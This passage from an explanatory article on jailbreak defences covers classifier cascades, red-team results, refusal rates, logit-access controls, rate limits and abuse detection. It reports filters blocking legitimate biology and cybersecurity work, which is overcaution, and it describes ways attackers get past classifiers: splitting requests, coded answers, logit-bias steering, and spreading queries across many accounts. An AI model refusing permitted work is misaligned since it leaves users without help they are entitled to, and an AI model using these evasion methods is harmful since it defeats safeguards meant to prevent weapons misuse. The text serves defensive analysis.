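Anthropic has published more measurements of such classifiers than most companies. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about what the model may discuss. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. In a public competition, however, people found one jailbreak that worked across the target questions. The first version also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic had described the change in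 refusals as not statistically significant.

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, and attackers exploited this. Some split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others had the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the response together with the prompt.

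Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal values, scores every exchange. The model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide.

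Paid testers attacked each version, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
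|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because the final system faced far fewer attempts than the older one. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed during testing. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the paid programme found some for the version with the small classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

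The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in its earlier paper. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the older design when it was rebuilt for these tests. Two of the intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

Classifiers can also make attacks that get past them less useful, because an attacker who has to disguise a request may get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

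### When the filter covers a whole subject

A refusal rate of 0.05% applies to narrow rules about weapons, and broader rules block many more queries. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to allow more harmless questions, which cut the number of diverted queries by about 85% in its own tests. The new rules still divert work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use the model for much of their research.

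In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. It began blocking more of them with Fable 5 so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. OpenAI also warns in its GPT-5.6 guidance that its cyber and biology classifiers may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because defensive and offensive tasks can look alike at first.

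Filters can interfere with outside testing too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Evaluators need a score with the filters on, because that is the only version the public can use, and a score with them off, because the filters otherwise affect the result.

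The interface could also withhold log probabilities whenever a classifier finds an exchange suspicious. With a probe like Anthropic's, this would leave about 94% of traffic unaffected. An attacker could infer from the missing values that the exchange had been flagged, so the provider would have to test whether that signal helped the attacker more than the log probabilities would have. Providers that stream responses should also hold back each token's log probabilities until the output classifier has checked that token.

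### Limits, monitoring and identifiers

Limits on requests work best against long searches. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need almost two years to send the 660,000 queries that the UK AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker with 100 accounts would need less than a week, so limits are effective only if checks on new accounts stop attackers from opening many of them. Limits do very little against text-only attacks that succeed within the first few prompts.

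An attacker improving a prompt tends to send many similar requests, so a provider can look for long runs of near-identical ones. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers often defeat such detectors. Spreading the requests over many accounts defeats any detector that watches one account at a time, and pooling requests from all accounts to catch this creates a serious privacy risk.

Honest customers also send many near-identical requests. A developer sorting headlines uses the same instructions thousands of times, and a researcher checking for silent model changes may send the same query every hour. Similar requests are stronger evidence of an attack when the model also refuses most of them and the account asks for log probabilities each time.

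Even a good detector will mostly flag honest accounts if attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. Closing all the flagged accounts would be a bad policy, but turning off their access to log probabilities until someone has reviewed them would cause much less harm.

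OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, which can let it restrict one person who sends harmful requests. Without these identifiers, a provider sees a mixture of honest and harmful requests from one account and may have to restrict the whole application. Restricting one person works only if the developer assigns identifiers honestly and makes it hard for that person to obtain another. OpenAI asks for identifiers that preserve users' privacy, so it can link a person's requests without needing their name.

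The table shows which levels of access each change affects. Changes to the interface mainly affect attackers who use the list of log probabilities. Only training still protects a model after someone has downloaded its weights.

| Change | Text only | Text with a top-k list | Logit bias, or writing the start of the reply | Fine-tuning through an API | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the list, or add noise | No effect | Raises the number of queries somewhat | Steering the reply still works | Affects only the list from the private copy | No effect |
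| Round to whole percentages | No effect | Hides openings below 0.5% | Steering still works | Affects only the list from the private copy | No effect |
| Stop logit bias from changing the values | No effect | Little effect without logit bias | Hides values outside the list; steering still works | Affects only the list from the private copy | No effect |
| Vet accounts, or return no values | No effect | Leaves most attackers with text only | Steering still works | Affects only the list from the private copy | No effect |
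| Train refusals to last longer | Helps | Helps, and makes the first list a poorer guide | Helps most when the attacker writes the opening | The customer's training may undo it | Can help until the attacker retrains the model |
| Train on attacks | Helps against similar attacks | Helps if training included attacks that use the list | Helps if training included these controls | The customer's training may undo it | Can help until the attacker retrains the model |
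| Add classifiers | Helps | Helps, and the list doesn't show their verdicts | Helps, because they read the finished text | Helps if the provider runs them on the private copy | No effect |
| Limit and monitor requests | Slows long searches | Slows searches, though the list makes them shorter | Slows long searches | Covers use of the copy; the provider must screen training data separately | No effect |
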